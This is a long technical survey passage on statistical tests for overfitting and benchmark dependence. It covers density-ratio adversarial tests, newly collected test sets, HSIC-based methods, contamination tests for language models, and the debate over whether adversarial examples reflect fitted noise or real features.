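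Werpachowski and colleagues justify the assumption for ImageNet by noting that its collectors didn't strictly require objects to be centred. But photographers tend to centre objects anyway. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all of the pictures were centred close-ups of the face, and statistical tests on the other categories also pointed to biased positions and sizes. Still, a five-pixel shift is only about 2% of the width of an ImageNet crop, while a two-pixel shift is about 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 crop, so the density should change less on ImageNet, though it is unknown whether the change is small enough for the assumption to hold.

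This kind of bias would also help explain why only the strongest rule rejected independence on the training set. If fitting changed only the number of errors, the nearest rule should have had more power, because it gives lower weights to the errors already in the data. The strongest rule can use longer shifts, where unequal densities matter more. Another possible explanation is that training changes which crops the network gets wrong, and the strongest rule is better at finding those crops.

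### The dispute over weak and realistic attacks

The NeurIPS reviewers of Werpachowski et al. read a version that still included CIFAR-10. One recommended acceptance partly because the paper gave evidence that popular architectures had overfit to that test set. None of the three reviews mentioned centring.

The reviewers of the paper by Werpachowski and colleagues disagreed about whether shifts make good adversarial examples. The most critical reviewer thought shifts were too limited, and wanted attacks that move or replace irrelevant items in a scene, like stickers on a stop sign. This reviewer argued that a shift large enough to cut a handwritten 7 down to a 1 would be too obvious to count as adversarial, while a smaller one would be weaker than standard attacks on individual pixels. Another reviewer rejected the objection because a perturbation should stay realistic, and shifting an image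 achieves that. The meta-review said that all the reviewers liked the results, and it passed on requests for more detail about the experiments and possibly better adversarial examples.

The ImageNet results support the complaint that the attack is weak, since even 120 possible shifts raised the error rate only slightly. But the attacks that the critic preferred have no known weights. For example, nobody knows how much rarer stop signs with a particular sticker are than stop signs without one, and using a weight of 1/2 for such an attack would produce false alarms. A shift that turned a 7 into a 1 would also fail, because it would change the true label and violate G1.

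The test needs the shifted picture to be as common as the original, which is a much stricter requirement than looking realistic. A picture of a frog two pixels off centre looks natural, but nobody can tell from a few examples whether such pictures are as common as centred ones.

### Later uses and possible extensions

Later work that uses or extends the test is hard to find. *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) describes it among earlier methods and notes that the claim of strong overfitting to CIFAR-10 was removed from the final version. No published version of the test appears to use learned density ratios, stronger perturbations or text, but the literature on reused benchmarks is large, so one may exist.

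Werpachowski and colleagues suggested all three directions. Stronger perturbations make the weights harder to calculate. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attack may raise or lower each value by one step or leave it alone, an image has 3^150,528 possible neighbours, and no computer could check which of them map to a given error. Many of those neighbours would also contain faint noise that real photographs lack, so G3 would fail.

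Learned density ratios would remove the need for G3. An analyst could train a second classifier to distinguish original images from perturbed ones and convert its odds into an estimate of h_g. But any error in the estimated weights would also affect T. If the unweighted adversarial error is 15% and the estimated weights are too high by 0.03 on average, T will be too high by 0.45 percentage points, about as much as the difference on CIFAR-10. The analyst would also have to train the second classifier on images outside the test set, or the weights would depend on the test sample.

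Researchers who study language models already compare scores on original and altered questions, but without density weights. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) applied McNemar's test to each model's answers on original and reworded benchmark questions. The test uses only the questions that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other, and checks whether changes from right to wrong are as common as changes from wrong to right.

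Rewording the questions would be a valid test of independence if it left their distribution unchanged. A model that had never encountered the benchmark would then be equally accurate on both versions, and the analyst would not need any weights. But rewording may replace common phrases with rarer ones, just as shifting an image moves a frog away from its usual position. A drop in accuracy could then mean that the model has memorised the original questions, or only that it handles unusual wording less well.

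A paired comparison can also miss changes that cancel out. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used paired t-tests to compare accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, and cautions that a high p-value does not show that a model is insensitive to paraphrasing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, some models changed many of their answers, but about as many became right as became wrong, so their accuracy did not differ significantly.

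## Other tests of dependence between a model and its evaluation data

The adversarial test can give a false alarm if shifted images are less common than the originals. Other tests compare a model's scores on the original test images and newly collected ones, or on benchmark questions and the same questions reordered or reworded. A difference in scores is evidence of dependence only if a model independent of the test data would do equally well on both versions.

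### Newly collected test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They drew the new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and paid crowd workers to check that each showed the right kind of object.

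They then ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet classifier from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point, so chance alone cannot explain the ImageNet drops.

Write e and R for the test error and the risk on the original distribution, and e′ and R′ for the same quantities on the new one. The difference in test error splits into three parts:

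e − e′ = (e − R) + (R − R′) + (R′ − e′).

The difference between a classifier's error rate on an old test set, e, and on a new one, e′, is the sum of three terms. Dependence on the old test set affects e − R, where R is the classifier's expected error on the distribution behind the old set. A change in difficulty affects R − R′, where R′ is its expected error on the distribution behind the new set. The third term, R′ − e′, is due to chance. Comparing the two error rates therefore tests the joint null hypothesis that the classifier is independent of the old test set and that both sets come from the same distribution. Rejecting it does not show which part is false.

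Recht and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing many classifiers from about a decade of research. Later classifiers had probably benefited from more tuning on the test set. If that tuning had caused the drop, gains on the old images should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and these lines fitted the results well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
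- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 images thus went with about 1.7 points on the new ones.

The slope of 1.69 makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because a harder test set lowers accuracy by fewer points for a classifier near 100% than for a weaker one. Recht and colleagues also sketch a model where accuracy depends on a classifier's skill minus an image's difficulty. They convert each accuracy to a value of a standard normal variable, so 84% becomes about 1. If the new images are harder but equally varied in difficulty, every classifier should fall by the same amount on this scale. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in their main table fell by 0.42 to 0.47, whether they started at 85.6% or 98.4%. The results therefore match a uniformly harder test set, with no sign that later classifiers had overfit more.

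They found more direct evidence of a change in difficulty by building three versions of the new ImageNet test set. All three used correctly labelled images from the same pool, but differed in how often the crowd workers had selected each image as an example of its class:

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
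| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points. The hardest version was meant to match the original images, which the workers had selected 71% of the time. The match may be poor because as few as ten workers judged each image. If the pool contained many unclear photographs, some of those chosen by seven out of ten workers would have been unclear ones that a larger group would have chosen less often.

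Matching the subject matter did not prevent the drop in accuracy either. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which describes the first replication, reports that images with the keyword "arabian" make up 1.14% of the new set and 1.12% of the original, and that the other horse and airplane keywords match about as closely.

Recht and colleagues conclude that a change in distribution is the leading explanation for the drop. They acknowledge that overfitting could still have contributed about the same amount to every classifier's drop, and that ruling this out would probably require a new sample from exactly the original distribution. An effect of half a point, like the one the adversarial test seemed to detect on CIFAR-10, would be too small to notice among drops this large.

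### Tuning on the test set under controlled conditions

Researchers can avoid a change in distribution by randomly dividing one pool of data. Fregonara and colleagues did this when they compared choosing settings by test score with choosing them by validation score. They made 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each of the five benchmarks. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool and trained 30 models with random settings and seeds. They call the difference in test accuracy between the two choices the adaptive overfitting gap. Both choices come from the same 30 models, so the gap comes only from the data used to choose. The next table shows their results for a synthetic version of handwritten digits (MNIST-1D), CIFAR-10 and a paraphrase-recognition task (MRPC).

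| Benchmark | Average gap, by architecture | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.76 to 2.54 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points | 48% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.21 to 1.41 points | 13% |

The null hypothesis is that choosing a model by its test score gives the better test result half the time, with ties counted as half a win. But the gap in test score can never be negative, because the model with the best test score cannot score lower than another of the thirty models. A positive gap in four of the 30 runs is enough for a significant result under the bootstrap method. The significant results on every benchmark are therefore unsurprising, and the sizes of the gaps are more informative.

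The gap could partly reflect better models, since the test set also contains real information about which settings work. To check, Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-10.1. The two choices did equally well, within the variation between runs, so the advantage did not carry over. Choosing settings directly on CIFAR-10.1 gained about 0.4 points, perhaps because luck matters more with only 2,000 images.

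Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed the rankings. They were identical on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. A model tuned on the test set would still have an advantage over one tuned on validation data.

The adversarial test would probably miss the gaps on CIFAR-10, because none exceeds 0.18 points, the minimum the test needs with 10,000 images. The gaps might be larger in practice, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and random search does not use them.

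### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables X and Y from n paired observations. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships between single numbers. HSIC can detect other relationships too, and each observation can be a long list of numbers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make an n × n table K of the similarity between every two observations of X. The usual measure is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how far apart "distant" is.
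2. Make a table L for Y in the same way.
3. Centre each table so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

In matrix notation,

HSIC = Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

where H = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ does the centring and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is large if observations with similar values of X also tend to have similar values of Y.

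For example, suppose X takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1 in four observations, and set the similarity to 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. If Y is also 0, 0, 1, 1, then HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If Y is 0, 1, 0, 1, then HSIC is 0. To test the null hypothesis that X and Y are independent, an analyst shuffles the values of Y many times and checks whether the original pairing gives an unusually high HSIC. Conditional versions of these statistics, which hold a third variable fixed, are useful for testing for spurious features.

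HSIC cannot directly test whether a trained model depends on its data. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, there is usually only one trained model, so there are no repeated pairs of model and data to compare. They instead use HSIC to compare a model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally for each input) on different images.

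### Comparing two halves of a data subset

Their *split-half* method is meant for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, for example after a privacy request. The method classifies a subset of images as used or not used in training:

1. Split the subset into two equal halves and record the model's activations on each.
2. Calculate HSIC between the halves 200 times, shuffling the second half each time.
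3. Repeat these steps for one reference set that the model trained on and another that it did not.
4. Assign the subset to the reference set whose 200 values have the more similar distribution.

The method does not require labels or the training of additional models. It outputs a classification rather than a p-value, so its false alarm rate is not set by a null hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks trained without 10% of their usual training images. They drew equal numbers of subsets from images used in training and images not used. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of "used" verdicts that are correct with the share of used subsets that are detected. A perfect score is 1, and labelling every subset "used" scores 0.67.

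| Dataset and network | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

With 1,000 images, the method is nearly perfect for some ResNet-18 networks but no better than always giving the same answer for AllCNN, a simpler network. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it wrongly classified 6% of unused subsets as used when applied to the next-to-last layer and 13% when applied to the output.

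Zhang and colleagues argue that these results arise because training on a subset leaves a shared trace in both halves. But the images in the two halves have no natural pairing, and shuffling would remove any that existed. In the four-observation example, HSIC averages about 0.15 over all orders of Y. In general, if k̄ and l̄ are the average similarities within the two halves and each half has n images, the average over shuffles is approximately (1 − k̄)(1 − l̄)/n. This average depends on how spread out the activations are within each half, not on any link between the halves.

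The method may therefore work because a network separates its training images more widely than new ones. This would also explain why an ordinary distance between distributions of activations did about as well with 2,000 images (an F1 score of 0.98, against 0.97). If so, a reference set of harder or easier images could skew the method's results, much as a harder new test set skews a comparison of accuracies.

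### Published and shuffled benchmark orders

For language models, the main worry is *benchmark contamination*, where the training text includes benchmark questions or answers. Developers rarely publish the training text, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests the null hypothesis that the model is independent of the benchmark. The test needs only the benchmark file and the probabilities the model assigns to text. If the questions are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so an independent model would not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. A model trained on the file may have memorised that order and therefore assign it a higher probability.

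The simplest version calculates the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random orders with a higher log-probability)/(m + 1).

This p-value is valid for any number of questions, but it cannot be lower than 1/(m + 1). To get smaller p-values, Oren and colleagues divide the file into consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This test is only approximately valid, and only when there are enough blocks.

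The test was tried on a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose training text contained ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The three test sets inserted once gave p-values of 0.16 to 0.48, so the test did not detect them. All those inserted ten times or more gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment with fewer copies, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues audited LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, and they warn that correcting for the number of tests would put it at the boundary of significance. As a control, they included a model trained only on biomedical text, which gave no significant results on the benchmarks in the main comparison.

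This test has an advantage over shifting photographs because a benchmark's publishers can make its questions exchangeable by shuffling them once before release. Every order is then equally likely, so the density ratio is exactly 1 and the test needs no weights. Existing files may be sorted or numbered, which would break exchangeability. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of MMLU's files.

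Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, permute a model's internal units to test whether two models started from independent random parameters. Two models trained on the same benchmark can still count as independent under this test, because it treats only the starting parameters as random.

### Original and reworded questions

Contaminated training text may contain a benchmark's questions separately, without preserving their order. Rewording tests check whether a model has memorized individual questions by comparing its performance on each original question and a reworded version with the same correct answer.

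In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen Inger, Elisha and colleagues describe the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), which uses a language model to reword each question. A parameter sets how strongly the questions are reworded. The null hypothesis is that the tested model performs equally well on the original and reworded questions. Across 32 models, modest rewording lowered performance on MMLU by 2.75% on average, and the drop was significant for more than 80% of the models. In the February 2025 version of the paper, which covered 26 models, those with higher original accuracy tended to lose more. This could mean that contamination had raised their scores, but the pattern would also arise without contamination, because a model that is mostly guessing has few correct answers to lose.

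Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, measure confidence, which can change even when the answer does not. They ask the model whether its own answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to "Yes". If dᵢ is this probability for the i-th original question minus the probability for its reworded version, the test statistic is

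t = d̄/(s/√n),

where d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n differences. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero or less, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination.

To validate the test, they trained two language models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a benchmark that was newer than the models. The test gave significant results for those questions, but not for 400 questions left out of training or for the original models. When they applied it to popular open models and benchmarks, they suspected some contamination in almost every case.

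By contrast, the audit by Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination. Both results could be right, because a model may have trained on individual questions without seeing the whole file in order several times. The rewording test could also produce false alarms if the reworded questions are harder.

Suppose every question has a common wording and a rare one, and 90% of a benchmark's questions use the common one. A model that has never encountered the benchmark correctly answers 80% of questions in the common wording and 70% of questions in the rare one. If a program switches every question to its other wording, the model's accuracy falls from 79% to 71%, even though the model is independent of the benchmark.

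Density-ratio weights would remove this false alarm. Common wordings make up 90% of the original questions and 10% of the altered ones, so each error on them should have a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each error on a rare wording should have a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weighted error rate is

0.1 × 0.2 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.21,

the same as on the original questions. A weight of 9 is possible because the program also rewords questions that the model gets wrong, which condition G2 of the adversarial test forbids. Such large weights would make the estimate noisy, and in practice nobody knows how common each wording is.

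A control group can make up for some of the missing information. An analyst can apply the same rewording to questions the model cannot have trained on and check whether the gap is larger for the suspected benchmark. The *PaCoST* experiment used 400 questions as such a control, but they came from one benchmark, so they cannot show how rewording affects others.

The absence of a gap is also weak evidence, because a model that has memorised the answer to a question may still give that answer when the question is reworded.

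### Where the methods differ from the adversarial test

| Method | What it can reveal that the adversarial test cannot | What it misses that the adversarial test could detect |
|---|---|---|
| New test set | Poor performance on new data, including poor performance caused by a shortcut | Overfitting smaller than the unknown change in difficulty |
| Controlled tuning | How much a particular way of choosing settings inflates the score | Dependence in a finished model whose history is unknown |
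| Split-half comparison | Training on a group of unlabelled images | Choosing a model by its test score without training on the test images |
| Shuffled order | Several copies of a benchmark file in a language model's training text | Dependence that leaves no memory of the order |
| Reworded questions | Memory of the wording of text questions | Dependence too small to distinguish from a change in difficulty |

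The last column applies if the adversarial test has valid weights and enough data, and if small alterations can make the model err. The test's main advantage is that it can in principle detect any dependence that makes errors too rare in the test set, whether the developers trained on the test images or only used the scores.

Of these methods, only a new test set can directly expose a shortcut, and only if it comes from a setting where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The test relies on this change in distribution, which is a nuisance when testing for overfitting.

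## Whether adversarial examples reveal noise or real features

A change too small for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer either because the classifier has fitted noise in its training images or because it has learned real features. In some experiments, the vulnerability comes from fitted noise. In others, the change works by altering patterns that also predict the label in new images.

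### Counting images near a decision boundary

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, used adversarial search to compare networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. They call an image x *critical* if the network gives a different answer at some nearby point x̂:

arg max f_i(x) ≠ arg max f_i(x̂), with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r.

Here f_i is the network's score for class i, and the condition on the right means no pixel value changes by more than r. The *critical sample ratio* is the fraction of images in a set that are critical. A high ratio means many images lie close to a decision boundary. The definition uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't require correct labels.

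The search for x̂ repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction given by the sign of a score's gradient and adds random noise, which helps it escape points where the gradient is zero. The search pulls back any pixel that moves more than r from its original value, and it stops once the classifier's answer changes. It can miss a nearby boundary, so the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one.

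Arpit and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio on validation images, with r = 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The ratio was much higher for networks trained on random labels or random inputs than for those trained on real data. It also rose as they replaced more of the training data with noise, from 20 to 80%.

The timing is better evidence of a link with memorisation. When some of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. The ratio then rose sharply as the network fitted the random labels.

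But the ratio also rose during training on real data, before levelling off. It has no null hypothesis or p-value, so an analyst with only one network cannot tell whether a high ratio comes from fitted noise or from classes that are hard to separate. Measuring it on the training images would also be misleading, because training keeps pushing the boundary away from images the network already classifies correctly.

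### How fitted label noise makes a classifier vulnerable

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. They distinguish the *natural error*, which is the risk R(f), from the *adversarial error*, which is the probability that f errs somewhere within a distance γ of a random input:

R_adv,γ(f) = P(f(z) ≠ Y for some z within γ of X).

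Suppose the data lie in small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and someone flips a small share of the training labels at random. With enough training examples, every ball will probably contain a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the training labels gets that example wrong, so an attacker can cause an error from any other point in the ball by moving that point at most 2ρ.

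For example, take 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, and flip 1% of the labels. The theorem requires

100/0.01 × ln(100/0.05) ≈ 76,000

training examples. With at least 95% probability, any classifier that fits all of them then has an adversarial error of 100% at a distance of 2ρ.

A classifier that fits mislabelled training points can still have zero risk. Sanyal and colleagues describe one that is wrong only at those points. If the inputs are continuous, a fresh input has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. This is an extreme case of *benign overfitting*, where a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well on fresh data. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that benign overfitting causes adversarial vulnerability in linear models with more parameters than training examples, even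 when the true function is robust.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a neural network that became vulnerable to adversarial examples by overfitting. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them could be made to change its answer on almost every test image with changes of only 0.01 per pixel. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

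Label noise only partly explains why ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but say that removing incorrect labels does not make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that the labelling mistakes people make do less harm than uniformly random ones.

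*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, tends to leave some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training errors of such networks and found both mislabelled images and correctly labelled images that were unusual for their class, so an image that a robust network fails to fit is not necessarily noise.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that really do predict the label. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is

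- *useful* if the average of y × φ(x) is positive;
- *robustly useful* if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image, within the allowed limits, to make y × φ as small as possible;
- *useful but non-robust* if it meets the first condition and clearly fails the second.

If y × φ averages 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average under attack is −0.3, so the feature helps the classifier on ordinary images but misleads it on attacked ones. Standard training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust.

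To test whether such features exist, they built a training set in which the labels looked wrong:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sends one class to the same other class.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the standard classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A cat might now have the label "dog" but still look like a cat.
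5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on the original test images, unaltered and with their correct labels.

The test accuracies were far above the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10. The last column is for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
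| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the task especially hard because every altered cat still has the visible features of a cat but is labeled "dog". A classifier that relied on those features would call ordinary cats dogs. The new classifier could do well on ordinary images only by learning from the small alterations. Since the test images were not used to make those alterations, the patterns it learned must also occur in new data and can't just be accidents of the original training set.

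This doesn't show that the patterns are part of what makes the label correct, because both sets of images come from the same benchmark, and a spurious feature found throughout it could produce the same result. Non-robust features also aren't necessarily spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. Conversely, a metal token on an X-ray might be a spurious feature that is robust, because tiny pixel changes do not hide it.

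### Leakage, distillation and examples that teach nothing

Several researchers published replies to the experiment in 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh checked whether the alterations also contained faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier trained on just ten robust features of the images with random targets reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain some of the experiment's accuracy with random targets. With the fixed rule, the linear classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance. The experiment's fixed-rule result is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features, although its accuracy was lower than with random targets.

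Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn useful features from mislabelled images without the alterations. He trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace sees this as a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels contain information about what the first network has learned.

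Distillation can also pass on fitted noise. In a small example, Wallace gave 32 points random labels, trained a network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network reproduced 23 of the 32 original labels. But those were the first network's training points, whereas Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on fresh test images, which fitted noise would not raise. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the distillation works only because the first network had learned features that generalise.

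Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't teach a new network anything useful about the original task. He looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different seeds, still gave the correct answer. These succeeded against the original network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack of the same size. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment:

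| Attack used to make the training set | Accuracy on the correct labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the second attack, the new network learned from the visible features and applied the fixed rule to ordinary images, so it labeled cats as dogs. The alterations had caused the first network to misclassify images, but they contained nothing that helped classify new ones.

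Both networks in the table predicted the shifted labels more often than the correct ones, so the visible features had more influence even under the standard attack. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite. The balance seems to depend on the attack, since Nakkiran's results with a different limit on the alterations were 33.2% and 27.3%.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues accept that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and say they never meant to claim that such examples cannot be bugs. They argue that fixing these bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

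### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Standard attacks gave 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, while attacks designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%. They then estimated how often an ordinary attack produces each kind of example.

Crawford and colleagues' measure uses four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random seeds. It divides the change that the alteration causes in these networks' average output by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the alteration shifts the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means the alteration exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an *adversarial bug*.

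For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the value was below 0.1 for 39.6% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by up to 3 levels out of 255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. This suggests that attacks often exploit bugs when the changes are small, but nearly always alter features that the networks share when the changes are larger.

Neither result shows whether a network has overfit. Networks trained on the same images could all fit the same wrong label, so an attack that exploits it would transfer and count as using a feature. A bug that appears with only one seed may come from the random starting parameters rather than a chance pattern in the data.

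Researchers also haven't settled whether non-robust features fully explain the remaining cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and standard training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy was 42.2% under attacks of 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They think non-robust features re-emerge during training even on the rebuilt images.

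### More features than dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store features. A layer with n units can represent n features without overlap by giving them perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means representing more than n features, so some directions must overlap. This works well when few features are active at once. Activating feature i with strength a_i also changes the reading of feature j by a_i × ⟨v_i, v_j⟩, where ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ is the inner product of the two features' directions.

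Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. On an ordinary image, one of them is active at strength 1 and adds 0.1 to the target's reading. The network can remove this interference by ignoring readings below 0.2. An attacker who raises all 50 features by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading (50 × 0.1 × 0.1), well above the threshold. The alteration looks like noise because it consists of many faint, unrelated features.

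Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the features active less often, the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training lowered the number of features represented per unit. The networks have no class labels, so mislabelled examples cannot be the cause of their vulnerability.

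The evidence from real networks is less direct, because researchers can't yet control how much superposition these networks have. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately than those of standard ones, as expected if the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. But reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and other properties of robust networks could also make their activations easier to reconstruct.

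Superposition is at least common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 dimensions.

The explanation is compatible with the existence of useful non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks learned from the relabelled images because the attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones, and the dropped features overlapped more with others than the retained ones did.

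### Error under attack and the density-ratio test

A high error rate under attack can therefore come from fitted noise, useful features, overlapping representations or some mixture, so it is not by itself evidence of overfitting. Ranking classifiers by it can also give the wrong order for accuracy on new images. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, the standard CIFAR-10 network erred on 99.3% of attacked images, which were altered by up to 8 levels, and on 5.9% of ordinary test images. The adversarially trained network erred on only 38.4% of the attacked images but on 12.2% of the ordinary ones, about twice the standard network's rate.

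The density-ratio test of Werpachowski and colleagues avoids this mistake by comparing the reweighted error with the ordinary error. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 5% and an attack raises its error rate to 50%. If the classifier is independent of the test set, the old and new errors together have an average weight of 0.1, so the weighted estimate is still 5% on average.

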